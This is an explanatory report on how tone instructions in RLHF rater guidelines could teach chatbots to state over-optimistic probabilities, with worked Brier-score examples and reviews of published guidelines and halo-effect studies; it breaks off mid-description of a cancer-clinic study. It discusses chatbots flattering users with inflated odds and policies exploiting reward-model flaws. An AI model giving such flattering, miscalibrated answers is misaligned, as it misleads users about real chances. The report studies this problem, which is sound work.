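# How tone-focused rater instructions can push reward models toward miscalibrated content

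## How rater instructions become a reward, and what tone and calibration mean

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model, the kind of AI system behind a chatbot, on people's judgements of its replies. A company pays raters (also called annotators or labelers) to compare replies and gives them written instructions, called a rater guideline, about what to prefer. A second model learns to predict the raters' choices, and the company then trains the chatbot to produce replies that this second model scores highly.

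Some guidelines contain a tone instruction, a passage that asks raters to reward how a reply sounds, such as encouraging, supportive or not preachy. A reply can sound encouraging while staying accurate, or it can encourage by giving the user better news than the evidence supports. A rater who has just read that good replies are encouraging may not distinguish the two. If enough raters reward overly good news, the chatbot could learn to inflate probabilities and make over-optimistic factual claims, although nobody asked for that.

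Suppose a writer asks a chatbot for the odds that a literary agent will accept a manuscript, and agents accept 10% of manuscripts in similar cases. One reply gives 10% and another gives 50%. Either number can appear in a warm reply or a plain one, but 50% is far too high whatever the tone. Whether raters could still prefer the 50% reply, and what would happen if they often did, depends on the steps between the rater guideline and the finished chatbot.

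### From guideline to label

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, divides the standard pipeline into three stages. The chatbot first learns to imitate example replies that people have written. A reward model then learns from comparisons between replies. Finally, the chatbot, called the policy, trains on the reward model's scores. Comparisons were introduced because some qualities have no single correct reply to imitate. The survey lists tone among these qualities, along with safety, politeness and creativity. People find it easier to pick the better of two replies than to write an ideal one.

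OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, is the best-known early case. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) report that they hired about 40 contractors after a screening test, wrote detailed instructions for each task and answered the raters' questions in a shared chat room. Raters ranked four to nine replies to each prompt, and each ranking yielded six to 36 pairwise comparisons. The reward model's training set covered 33,000 prompts.

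Instructions leave much to the rater's judgment. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an earlier project, supplemented them with about 100 example comparisons. Its raters still disagreed often, even when they understood the task the same way, because there is no clear right answer when two replies are similar. For InstructGPT, two raters agreed 72.6% of the time. Random disagreement mostly cancels out over tens of thousands of comparisons, but a bias that raters share does not, and the guideline can create one because all of them have read it.

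Today a company typically buys its comparisons from a specialised firm. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, Lambert describes the buyer and seller agreeing on intricate instructions covering many corner cases and priorities. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model had been released with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it, and that nobody outside the companies knows how much of the latest models' data comes from people and how much from AI raters.

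A rater's judgement is reduced to a preference label, which records that the rater chose one reply over another. The rating screen may offer eight degrees of preference, but training commonly keeps only which reply won. Lambert adds that the winning reply need not be correct, because it only has to beat the alternative and both may be wrong. The label also omits the rater's reason. If a rater prefers a warm reply that gives a figure of 50% to a plain one that gives 10%, the label is the same whether the rater chose it for its warmth or its number.

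### From label to policy

The reward model turns labels into scores. Developers usually build it from a language model, replacing the final layer with one that outputs a single number, r, for any reply to a prompt. A formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 connects the scores with the choices:

P(rater prefers A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

Here σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give A a 50% chance of being chosen, a lead of 1 gives it 73%, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. During training, the model scores both replies in a labelled pair, and an algorithm adjusts its parameters so that the formula assigns a higher probability to the rater's choice. The predictions depend only on the difference between scores, so, as Liu and colleagues point out, adding the same amount to every score leaves them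 unchanged. A reward therefore does not measure truth on a fixed scale.

The formula can also convert preference rates into score differences. If 60% of labels favour a reply that gives a 50% estimate over one that gives 10% in the same tone, the best-fitting score difference is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The reward model then scores the inflated estimate higher, whatever the raters had in mind. A gain in warmth can also offset a loss in accuracy, because the reward model compresses different features into one number. *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from Lambert's RLHF Book, lists helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness among those features.

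In the last stage the policy writes replies, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring replies more likely. The quantity to maximise is

average reward − τ × KL(policy, reference model)

The KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution of replies has moved from that of a reference model, normally the model produced by the first stage, and τ sets the strength of the penalty for moving. Liu and colleagues explain that without this penalty the policy may drift and exploit flaws in the reward model instead of improving. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), the penalty limits good and bad movement alike, and even a small reward difference can shift a lot of probability between replies. Some developers skip the separate reward model and fit the policy directly to the labels, using direct preference optimisation.

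None of these stages compares the 10% or the 50% with what literary agents did. After the policy has been trained to imitate examples, the raters' choices are the only evidence of quality it receives.

### Scoring a stated probability

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Checking it takes many cases, because a writer told they have a 10% chance of finding an agent may find one even if that estimate was right. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, an expert group in weather science, describes checking a whole set of forecasts against a set of outcomes.

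The simplest measure is the signed error, which is the mean forecast minus the observed frequency. A chatbot that gives every such writer a 10% chance has a signed error of zero, and one that gives them all 50% has an error of +40 percentage points. A positive error indicates optimism only if the event is good news. If the writers had asked about rejection, which happens in 90% of cases, an optimistic forecast of 50% would have a signed error of −40 points. Opposite errors can also cancel. If a chatbot gave half the writers a 0% chance and the other half 20%, its signed error would be zero even though every forecast was wrong.

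The Brier score closes that gap by squaring each error before averaging. An event that happens counts as 1, an event that does not happen counts as 0, and a lower score is better. For a stated probability f and a true frequency p, the expected score is p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f². The two numbers in the manuscript example come out as follows:

- Stating 10%: 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.081 + 0.009 = 0.09
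- Stating 50%: 0.1 × 0.5² + 0.9 × 0.5² = 0.025 + 0.225 = 0.25

The expression simplifies to p(1 − p) + (f − p)². The first term, 0.09 here, is uncertainty that no forecaster with only the base rate can remove. The second is the cost of stating the wrong number, and for the 50% reply it is 0.4², or 0.16. (The meteorologist who devised the score, Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, added up the errors for both outcomes, acceptance and rejection, so his version gives 0.18 and 0.50.)

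| Tone | Reply | Signed error | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | "The chance of acceptance is about 10%." | 0 | 0.09 |
| Warm | "Finishing a book takes real persistence, and I hope it finds a home. The chance of acceptance is about 10%." | 0 | 0.09 |
| Plain | "The chance of acceptance is about 50%." | +40 points | 0.25 |
| Warm | "Finishing a book takes real persistence, and I hope it finds a home. The chance of acceptance is about 50%." | +40 points | 0.25 |

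Warmth changes neither score, because the formulas contain only the stated number and the outcome. The warm sentence praises the writer's persistence and expresses a hope, without making any claim about the manuscript. "This is a strong manuscript" would sound just as kind, but it is a factual claim, and possibly an over-optimistic one. Because the warm sentence adds no such claim, the table contains matched pairs of replies that differ in only one respect. The two warm replies differ in the number, and the two 10% replies differ in tone.

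Brier wanted a scoring scheme that would "influence the forecaster in no undesirable way". He had seen forecasters predict something other than what they expected because it would score better. Under his score, a forecaster who believes the chance is 10% gets the best expected result by saying 10%. A reward model fitted to raters' choices doesn't guarantee this, because it rewards saying 10% only to the extent that raters prefer that answer.

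### Over-optimism is not overconfidence

The Brier score does not record direction. If agents accepted half of all manuscripts, a forecast of 90% and a forecast of 10% would have the same expected score, 0.41, though one flatters the writer and the other crushes them. Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, a test of whether language models lean towards good news, object to the usual calibration metrics on this ground. Their alternative puts two separate questions to a model, one about the chance of success and one about the chance of failure, and computes

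skew = stated success − (100 − stated failure)

Suppose a model gives the manuscript a 50% chance of acceptance and, asked separately, an 80% chance of rejection, which implies a 20% chance of acceptance. Its skew is 50 − 20 = +30 points. Calculating skew doesn't require the true frequency, so the measure can be used on everyday questions where nobody knows it. But skew measures only whether the two answers are consistent, so a model that answers 50% to both questions has a skew of zero even though it overstates the writer's true 10% chance by 40 points.

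"Overconfidence" is a looser word. In *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (*Psychological Review*, 2008), Moore and Healy found that psychologists used it for three things: overestimating one's own performance or chance of success, overrating oneself relative to others, and being too certain that one's beliefs are accurate. Overestimating a chance of success is close to what Dricu, Bührer and colleagues, in *Warmth and competence predict overoptimistic beliefs for out-group but not in-group members* (2018), call unrealistic absolute optimism, a personal forecast that is more favourable than an objective standard justifies, such as the actual odds of winning a lottery. This similarity explains much of the confusion between "overconfidence" and "optimism".

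Over-optimistic content is a stated probability or factual claim more favourable than the evidence supports, whoever it is about and whatever its tone. Overconfidence is more certainty than the evidence warrants, whether the news is good or bad, so a model could be overconfident about a grim diagnosis. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured overconfidence and found that the five models studied overestimated the probability that their own answers were correct by between 20% and 60%.

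The manuscript example shows the opposite case. A 50% reply is far too optimistic, even though 50% is as uncertain as a yes-or-no forecast can be. Teaching a chatbot to sound less sure would not fix this. Hedging might even make the forecast worse, because when good news is unlikely, moving the estimate towards 50% makes it more flattering.

### Four links

The claim that tone instructions make chatbots over-optimistic joins four links into a chain:

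1. **The instruction changes the labels.** Raters who work under a tone instruction choose a 50% reply over a 10% reply in the same tone more often than raters who work without it.
2. **The labels change the reward model.** Its scores now show a reward gap in favour of inflated odds: the average reward of replies that state 50%, minus the average reward of replies that state 10%, rises when tone is equal.
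3. **The reward model changes the policy.** Training on those scores moves the chatbot towards the replies they overvalue, in spite of the penalty for moving.
4. **The policy states inflated odds or facts.** The change reaches the content of answers to new questions, beyond their manner.

Each link needs its own evidence because any one of them can fail on its own. Raters might reward warmth but still mark down the 50%, and the labels would then teach the chatbot to be kinder without making it less accurate. Their preference might be too weak for a reward model to learn amid ordinary disagreements. The penalty might keep the policy close to where it started, or training might change its tone but not its numbers.

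Even for the last link, which looks the easiest to test, the result depends on how the question is worded. When a scenario stated the base rate, such as an acceptance rate of 25%, every model that Cho and Koshiyama tested repeated it with no skew. When the models had to work out a probability for themselves, all 16 skewed one way or the other, 14 of them towards optimism. A chatbot will probably repeat the 10% if the question mentions it, so a fair test has to withhold the figure. Even then, the test can't show where a finished chatbot's skew came from, because it could have come from the text the model first learned from, the example replies it imitated or the raters' labels.

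## What rater guidelines say about tone, and whether wording changes labels

The first step in this process is the effect of a guideline's wording on raters' choices. Companies seldom publish their rater guidelines. The public ones mostly cover helpfulness, accuracy and harm, and several never mention warmth or encouragement. They do set how much accuracy raters may give up for a reply that is better in some other way, and any tone instruction would have to work within those limits.

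### What can outrank accuracy

When InstructGPT's raters labelled training data, OpenAI told them to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness, so the reward model learned from labels made with those priorities. For the final evaluations, OpenAI told raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about", as Ouyang and colleagues wrote. OpenAI did not use that order in training because the criteria conflict when a user asks for something harmful, and resolving the conflict would have meant deciding when the model should refuse.

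The wording in the paper comes from the evaluations. A helpful output follows the user's intention and helps with the task, for instance by using clear language and not rambling. A truthful output is accurate and doesn't mislead. If someone asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the reply should reject the premise, not answer "It's not totally clear." Neither definition mentions encouragement. The closest rule about tone is under harmlessness, which includes treating people with kindness, respect and consideration, and it seems aimed mainly at abuse and prejudice. The same list warns against bad real-world advice, so a rater comparing a kind reply that puts the writer's chances at 50% with a curt one that puts them at 10% could cite harmlessness in favour of either.

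Even in this version, truthfulness doesn't always take priority. Raters should pick the more helpful output if it is much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and the task is not a high-stakes one such as therapy, a loan application, or medical or legal advice. Questions about a manuscript are not on that list, so a rater could apply the exception in good faith if they thought 50% was a bit generous and didn't know it was five times the true rate. For borderline cases, OpenAI suggested that raters ask which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant, which depends partly on what is pleasant to hear.

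Putting helpfulness first in training did not make InstructGPT less truthful overall. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that often lead models to repeat common falsehoods, most sizes of InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers somewhat more often than GPT-3, the model OpenAI started from. InstructGPT also invented facts less often in tasks such as summarising a supplied text. This is evidence that a guideline can rank accuracy second without producing falsehoods, presumably because a true reply is usually also the more helpful one. But neither test covers questions about the odds of something the user hopes for, where a false answer may seem more helpful than a true one. OpenAI also compared models before and after training rather than training one under each guideline, so the results don't show what the opposite order would have done.

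NVIDIA published a much longer guideline with its dataset of more than 40,000 comparisons. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes the work of more than 6,400 raters, who scored replies from 1 to 5 on correctness and completeness, coherence and clarity, complexity of language, verbosity, and overall helpfulness, and then stated a preference. None of the five scales measures warmth. Overall helpfulness comes first in deciding the preference and correctness second, which resembles the order OpenAI used in training. The resemblance is partly superficial, because NVIDIA's helpfulness score is meant to take into account the other four scores and any other relevant quality they miss. A rater who likes encouragement can therefore reward it under helpfulness without being instructed to.

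The NVIDIA guideline is more exact about accuracy than OpenAI's. Raters may use a search engine to check facts, and they weigh an error by its effect on the answer. If a user asks who won the Euro 2024 football tournament, a reply with the right winner but the wrong date and city beats one with the right date and city but the wrong winner, because the user wanted to know the winner. By the same reasoning, an inflated probability is a serious error when the user has asked for the odds. Raters should also generally prefer a reply that acknowledges uncertainty when a question has no definite answer. A rater who follows these instructions and has some idea of the true rate should mark down the 50% reply.

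However, raters don't rate many of the questions where good news matters most. NVIDIA had them skip every request for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice, including questions from people who feel depressed or suicidal. A reward model trained on these labels will still score an answer about whether a treatment will work, but it has to extrapolate from what raters liked in answers on other topics.

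Mercor's *Example RLHF guidelines*, a sample from a firm that recruits people to train AI models, are much shorter. Raters rank outputs by "helpfulness, accuracy, and harmlessness — in that order", and explain any trade-offs in writing. The guidelines include no rule about tone. The stated goal is a model "calibrated to behave according to human expectations". This differs from calibration in forecasting, where stated probabilities match how often events happen, so a chatbot could meet raters' expectations and still give wrong probabilities.

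In its early work on RLHF, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant* (2022), Anthropic went further and left the meaning of "helpful" largely to its raters. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), which argues that rater responses often do not record real preferences, points out that one person may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. Checking whether raters are consistent will not expose the difference, since each can apply their own reading consistently. So even under a guideline with no tone instruction, some raters may already reward support. Adding the instruction would then increase their number or the weight they give to support, and a fair experiment has to measure that change from the existing level rather than from zero.

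### Guidelines that do mention tone

By Google's account, its rating work in 2023 separated tone from accuracy. *Google's Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors* (Alba, 2023), a Bloomberg report, described people who rated answers from Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, for as little as $14 an hour. Several worried that they were judging answers about medication doses and state laws without any expertise. Google replied that some of the workers concerned about accuracy may have been rating tone, presentation and other attributes instead. It added that such ratings don't directly affect what its models produce and aren't the only way it promotes accuracy.

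Splitting the work like this can be sensible, because a rater who judges only tone does not have to vouch for the facts, and the company can have someone else check them. The risk arises if the company then uses the tone ratings in a reward without accuracy ratings. A rater judging only tone has no reason to mark down the 50% reply, and may well think it sounds more encouraging than the 10% reply.

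Google told raters scoring answers for helpfulness that the answers should not contain inaccurate, deceptive or misleading information. But it let them rely on what they already knew or on a quick web search, and told them, "You do not need to perform a rigorous fact check." In one worked example, an answer about Michael Jackson dated his film *Moonwalker* to 1983, five years too early. Google classed the mistake as minor because the question was who Jackson is. NVIDIA's rule about the football tournament is similar, but NVIDIA encouraged its raters to look things up. According to Alba, some of Google's deadlines were as short as three minutes.

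In July 2025 Business Insider reported on leaked rules for another Google project, called Mint. These included rules against "preachy" replies, such as those urging users to change their view. A company might reasonably want such a rule, because a user who asks for a steak recipe does not want a paragraph about the ethics of meat.

In one of the InstructGPT evaluations, OpenAI explicitly told raters to put manner above content. Raters saw the start of a sentence, which might be rude or violent, and ranked several machine-written continuations by how well each carried on "in a respectful, plausible, and non-toxic manner". If all the continuations were plausible, raters were to give differences in toxicity more weight than differences in plausibility. Ouyang and colleagues give the example that if output A is a bit more plausible than output B but also a bit more toxic, B should rank higher.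 This is harmless when the task is to finish a sentence, because no fact is at stake. Under an equivalent rule for advice, with "encouraging" in place of "non-toxic", raters would have to prefer a somewhat less accurate reply if it were more encouraging.

OpenAI also publishes the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the company's formal framework for model behaviour. It describes the chatbot OpenAI wants and is not a set of instructions to raters. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* says an earlier version had a section called "Be approachable", which made the default conversational style warm, empathetic and helpful. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the document around five values, including care, and honesty and transparency, and retired much of the detailed style guidance. This removed some text that could have become tone instructions for raters. It also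 leaves more to judgement, as Anthropic did with "helpful". A rater or an AI model applying the value of care must decide whether giving a discouraging number is caring.

The guidelines whose priorities are public compare as follows.

| Guideline | Tone | Accuracy | Which wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, training labels (Ouyang and colleagues) | Not described | One of three criteria | Helpfulness before truthfulness |
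| InstructGPT, final evaluations (Ouyang and colleagues) | Kindness and respect, as part of harmlessness | Accurate and not misleading | Truthfulness before helpfulness, with an exception for small errors; no order between truthfulness and harmlessness |
| InstructGPT, toxicity test (Ouyang and colleagues) | Respectful and non-toxic | Plausibility only | The less toxic output, if all are plausible |
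| HelpSteer3 (Wang and colleagues) | No rule | Detailed scale; web search allowed | Overall helpfulness, then correctness |
| Sample guideline (Mercor) | No rule | Accurate, complete and not misleading | Helpfulness before accuracy |
| Bard, 2023 (Alba) | A separate rating task for some raters, according to Google | Not misleading; quick check only | No rule reported |

### How a tone rule can reach content

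The rule against preachy replies is the most direct way a tone instruction could penalise accurate content. Suppose a writer tells the chatbot that an agent will probably take their book, and asks how to spend the advance. A reply that puts the chance at 10% urges the writer to change their view. Most raters would presumably see that correcting a mistake is different from moralising, but the rule's literal wording covers both, and a rater in a hurry may apply it literally. In OpenAI's evaluations, correcting the user earned credit, because raters were to prefer a reply that rejected the false premise about Hillary Clinton. NVIDIA had a checkbox for replies that should have addressed a false premise but did not. A chatbot that corrects its user could therefore score higher under one guideline and lower under another, although both were meant only to improve answers.

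A tone rule can also do damage when the guidelines don't rank it against other rules. If a company adds "good replies are encouraging" to a list that already contains "good replies are accurate", each rater has to decide how much accuracy to give up for encouragement. Ouyang and colleagues tried to specify the trade-off with their exception for outputs that are much more helpful and only slightly less truthful, but "slightly" is hard to apply to a probability. If the true probability is 10%, an answer of 20% is off by ten percentage points but is also double the true figure, so raters could disagree about whether the error is slight.

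Working conditions also favour tone over accuracy. A rater can tell whether a reply is encouraging as soon as they read it, but finding out how often literary agents accept manuscripts takes a search and some judgement about the results. A rater who has three minutes and permission to skip the rigorous check may not start, and then chooses between the replies based on the tone instruction. This can happen even when raters don't confuse kindness with truth, though the halo effect, in which a good impression of one quality raises ratings of others, would make it worse.

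Worked examples in guidelines can also let instructions about tone affect how raters judge content. Guidelines rely on examples because a word like "supportive" is hard to define. Suppose the guideline for a writing assistant illustrates it with four replies, all of which tell the user their work is promising. The examples are meant to teach tone, but they all give good news, and none shows that a supportive reply can include a low estimate. Adding a warm reply that gives the work a 10% chance of success would correct this.

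InstructGPT's raters answered yes-or-no questions about each output, including whether it contained made-up information or harmful advice. But a rater could mark an output as containing an invented fact and still rank it first, and the reward model was trained only on the overall ranking. Similarly, NVIDIA's raters gave a separate correctness score, but an ordinary reward model trained on their preferences doesn't use it.

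Filtering labels for agreement may strengthen any preference that most raters share. NVIDIA collected three to five judgements for each pair, kept the three that agreed most closely, and dropped the pair if even those three differed widely. This removes careless work. But if three of five raters prefer the encouraging 50% reply and two mark it down for the number, the filter can discard the two dissenting judgements and leave labels that look unanimous.

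### Whether raters follow the wording

All of these routes work only if the text of a guideline changes what people do. Several experiments support this, though most used tasks simpler than comparing chatbot replies.

The best evidence on examples comes from *Don't Blame the Annotator* (Parmar, Mishra and colleagues, 2022), which examined 14 datasets for testing language understanding. Crowdworkers had written the questions after reading instructions with sample questions. For each dataset, the researchers identified the most common word pattern in the samples and searched for it in the workers' questions. On average, 72.7% of the samples and 60.5% of the collected questions contained the pattern. In one dataset about how long events last, every sample used "how long", as did 87.6% of the questions in the finished test set, although workers could have written "for how much time" or "what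 is the duration of" instead.

A match like that could reflect the task, since questions about duration tend to begin with "how long". To check, the researchers compared two of the datasets with questions that workers wrote after reading instructions without examples. The favourite pattern was substantially rarer in those questions. Giving more examples did not necessarily help. In five of the 14 datasets, workers used the pattern more often than the instructions had, and those five had relatively many examples. These workers were writing questions, however, and it is easier to imitate a phrase when writing than when choosing between two finished replies. They still picked up a feature of the examples that nobody had asked them to copy, and that finding carries over to rating.

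Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, studied a task closer to rating, because their workers judged existing text. Workers saw 100 film reviews and 100 common-sense questions, each with its correct answer (for a review, whether it was positive or negative), and marked the words that were important for that answer. Three people marked every item. The texts stayed the same, but the instructions came in seven versions. Four were loosely worded, asking for "words" or "parts" that "support" the answer or are "critical for predicting" it. Two others added four worked examples to one of these versions, one marking single words and the other whole phrases. The last told workers to mark a word if removing it would lower their confidence in the answer.

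The share of each review that workers marked as important ranged from 21% under the removal test to 45% with examples of whole phrases, so changing the instructions alone more than doubled it. The clearest comparison is between the two versions with examples, which differed only in the examples. Workers who saw single words marked 36% of a review, and those who saw phrases marked 45%. The gap was smaller for the common-sense questions, at 33% against 38%.

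Small changes in wording had effects that were hard to predict. In the instructions about "words", replacing "support" with "critical for predicting" lowered the share of the film reviews that workers marked from 36% to 29%, but raised the share of the common-sense questions from 32% to 43%. Chiang and Lee found no meaningful pattern among the four loose versions. The differences may be partly noise, but they suggest that a tone instruction's dictionary meaning may not predict its effect. On the reviews, workers agreed most closely when they used the removal test. Worked examples did not improve agreement, so they can shift how people label without making them more reliable.

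The instruction also changed which conclusion a researcher would draw. The marked words served as a standard for judging methods that try to explain a computer model's decisions. Measured against the words from the removal test, Integrated Gradients scored higher than the plain Gradient method, 0.47 to 0.42. Measured against the words from workers who had seen whole phrases, it scored lower, 0.34 to 0.41. Reward models are similarly exposed to the effects of instructions because they learn from human judgements.

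An instruction can only influence people who read it. In an earlier part of the same project, workers with weaker approval records left about 17% of the common-sense items with no word marked, even though the instructions included a clear warning that such work would be rejected. Workers with the best records left about 1.7% unmarked. The main experiment used a hand-picked group. A tone instruction may therefore have its strongest effect on conscientious raters, whom companies try to hire.

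### Evidence from preference data

HelpSteer3 allows a rough comparison of preference ratings made with and without an added instruction. Its raters explained each preference in a sentence or two, and Wang and colleagues searched the explanations for words linked to each quality in the guideline. Words about correctness, such as "accurate" or "missing", appeared in 49.4% of explanations, and words about length and detail in 31.2%. For programming questions, NVIDIA had also told raters to consider whether the code had enough comments. Explanations mentioned length and detail in 38.0% of those cases, against 31.3% for general questions, and the researchers think the added instruction is the likely reason. But the two groups had different raters and different questions, which could also explain the gap. The explanations also show what raters had in mind or thought worth writing down, which may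 not be exactly what decided their choices.

The same dataset suggests that raters receive instructions beyond the written guideline. Scale AI supplied the raters for general, scientific and programming questions, and another firm, Translated, supplied them for questions in languages other than English. Although the guideline was largely the same, Scale AI's raters most often called one reply clearly better, while Translated's results clustered around a tie. Wang and colleagues suspect that a firm may train its raters, openly or not, to give stronger judgements, though the questions in other languages may also have been easier. If a vendor told its raters in a training session to favour upbeat replies, the published guideline would not show it.

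Ghafouri and colleagues examined the wording of the material being rated, rather than the wording of the instructions. In existing data from 100 people who had scored prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100, they found three pairs of prompts that they considered equivalent in meaning. When the same person had rated both prompts in a pair, the scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to boost its power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. In a second dataset, one person rated the same exchange of greetings, "Hello" and an offer of help, three times and gave it scores of 10, 50 and 100.

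Three pairs of prompts are a small sample, and 70.8% of the scores on them stayed within 15 points. The most relevant finding for tone instructions is that less consistent raters also gave lower harm scores, by about 13 points on average. Excluding the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts, so their inconsistency did not cancel out in the average. If raters have no firm view on whether 10% or 50% is the better answer, a phrase in the guideline can sway them more easily, and it would push many of them the same way. This is an inference, because the researchers never varied the instructions.

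Much depends on how firmly a guideline sets the criteria, and Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, think that many guidelines are too loose. Companies and researchers often let raters, especially experts, decide what counts, and rely on the reward model to learn the criteria from the labels. Hou's team analysed two datasets in which researchers had compared scientific answers. In the smaller one (169 comparisons), an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival was 21.4 percentage points more likely to win. In the larger one (12,249 comparisons), length had no reliable effect. The datasets differed in their raters, answers and collection methods, and the results are correlations, so the contrast can't be attributed to instructions. It does show that companies can't assume people will give a surface feature the same weight in every dataset.

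The strongest evidence against an effect of wording comes from AI raters. Hou and colleagues had four language models judge the same kind of answers, then added a sentence to the prompt telling them not to be swayed by length. Each model made the same choice at least 97% of the time, even though three of the four had shown a bias towards longer answers. Asking the models to reason step by step changed more choices, but agreement was still at least 84%.

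A small change can still matter if it always goes the same way. If 3% of all choices switched from the 10% reply to the 50% reply, an even split would become 53 to 47. Under the formula that reward models use, the inflated reply would then lead by ln(0.53/0.47), or about 0.12. The sentence about length was also an instruction for the models to ignore a feature, and an instruction to reward one might work differently. Guideline wording can affect reward models even more directly when they write out an analysis before giving a score. NVIDIA trained some of these models with a short version of its criteria in the prompt. A tone instruction in such a prompt would act on the reward model itself, as well as on the people who supplied its labels.

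### The comparison nobody in these studies made

None of these experiments compares the accuracy of the replies chosen by two groups of raters who see the same replies and follow the same guideline, except that one group's version includes a tone instruction. Parmar and colleagues studied how people write questions, and Chiang and Lee studied how people mark words. Ghafouri and colleagues reworded the prompts, and Hou and colleagues gave their one instruction about a surface feature to machines. The claim that asking for encouraging replies leads raters to prefer inflated odds is therefore still an inference from related results.

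Existing preference data can't show whether a guideline's wording changes labels, because the raters for a given dataset usually all worked under the same guideline. Ouyang and colleagues split their raters into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the held-out group's choices 69.6% of the time, nearly as often as they did for the raters in their training data (72.4%). Most of what the models learned was evidently common to raters in general. But these shared preferences could come from the instructions or from tastes that people bring to the job, and separating the two would require labels collected under a second guideline.

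Related results show that people respond to instructions and examples, so raters told to favour encouraging replies will very probably choose more of them. It is much less certain that they will also come to favour a reply that gives odds of 50% over one that gives 10% when both are equally warm. That probably depends on the examples beside the instruction, whether the guidelines explicitly rank accuracy above tone, and whether raters have time to look up the odds. A guideline that asks for encouragement and includes an example of a kind reply that gives low odds might even make raters more alert to false hope than one that never mentions tone.

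## Why raters may take good news for kindness

In the manuscript example, a rater told to reward support might choose the warm 50% reply over the equally warm 10% reply because the higher number seems more supportive. Three habits of judgement could cause this. The halo effect may lead a rater who likes a reply overall to think better of its details. A rater may also see giving good news as a kind act in itself. And a rater in a hurry may judge the tone without checking the number.

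Of these habits, only the belief that good news is kind gives a rater a reason to prefer a 50% reply to a 10% reply when both are equally warm. The halo from warm wording helps both replies equally, though it can lead a rater to choose a warm reply with a wrong number over a plain reply with the right one. Failing to check the numbers doesn't favour either reply. But the halo and the missing check both make the rater more likely to overlook the error once the belief has led them to prefer 50%.

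### The halo effect

*The Halo Effect* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reports an experiment in which 118 University of Michigan students watched one of two filmed interviews with the same college instructor, a Belgian with a marked accent. In the warm version he welcomed class discussion and respected his students. In the cold version he allowed little discussion and set weekly quizzes because he didn't trust students to do the reading. Students who saw the warm version liked him much more (5.48 against 3.18 on an eight-point scale). Most of them also found his appearance and mannerisms appealing, while most of those who saw the cold version found the same features irritating. His accent divided the first group about equally and irritated the great majority of the second.

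The instructor might have smiled more when he played the warm part. To check, the researchers showed both interviews without sound to another 34 students, who rated his appearance and mannerisms almost the same in each. His words had therefore changed how people judged his looks.

Most students denied that their liking for him had affected their other ratings. Those who saw the cold version believed instead that his looks, manner and accent had made them like him less. The researchers' explanation afterwards did little to change students' minds. This weakens a common safeguard in preference data, which is to have raters explain their choices. NVIDIA asked its raters to do this, but a rater influenced by the halo effect could sincerely write "more accurate" about a response whose tone they liked.

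The students rated the instructor's accent, which is a matter of taste, but never judged whether anything he said was true, as a rater must when a reply gives an acceptance rate. However, Nisbett and Wilson distinguish a strong halo, which overrides information people already have, from a weak one, which only fills in what they don't know. Their result supports the strong kind, but a rater who doesn't know how often agents accept manuscripts would need only the weak kind to assume that a pleasant reply has the figure about right. The later paper *When You're Hot, You're Hot!* came closer to testing judgements of competence. It found that students who had heard that a lecturer was warm rated him a more effective teacher than students who had heard that he was cold.

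*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) found signs of a halo effect among people rating AI replies. Crowdworkers marked errors in news summaries, product descriptions and answers to how-to questions. As an attention check, the researchers included replies that the same model had written for a different request. These replies were irrelevant, but their facts were no worse than usual. The instructions told the crowdworkers to judge facts regardless of the request and to keep the criteria separate where possible. The crowdworkers still marked the mismatched replies as factually wrong, and as self-contradictory, more often than the others.

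The researchers suspect that people decide early that a reply is bad and then expect to find errors in it. Some may instead have taken "factually incorrect" to mean "the wrong answer to this question", which would explain the extra factual errors they reported but not the extra contradictions. In either case, the bad impression came from irrelevance, so it doesn't follow that a warm tone creates an equally strong good impression.

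### Hopeful news and perceived compassion

The best evidence that good news itself seems kind comes from a cancer clinic in Houston. In *Patient Perception of Physician Compassion*, Tanco, Rhondali and colleagues (2015) showed 100 patients with advanced cancer two videos of about four minutes each. In both, a doctor talked to a patient who had already received several lines of chemotherapy, was in poor physical condition and was not a good candidate for more. In the less optimistic video, the doctor explained clearly that no treatment options remained. In the more optimistic one, he added vague information about possible future treatments and mentioned that the patient might have more treatment if her condition improved.

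The researchers tried to keep the doctor's manner constant by having him make five empathic statements and hold the same posture in each video. Two actors of similar age and appearance each recorded both messages. Three of the researchers then looked for differences by watching the videos without sound and listening to them without pictures. After each video, patients rated the doctor on five scales, such as warm to cold and caring to uncaring. The ratings added up to a score from 0 (most compassionate) to 50 (least).

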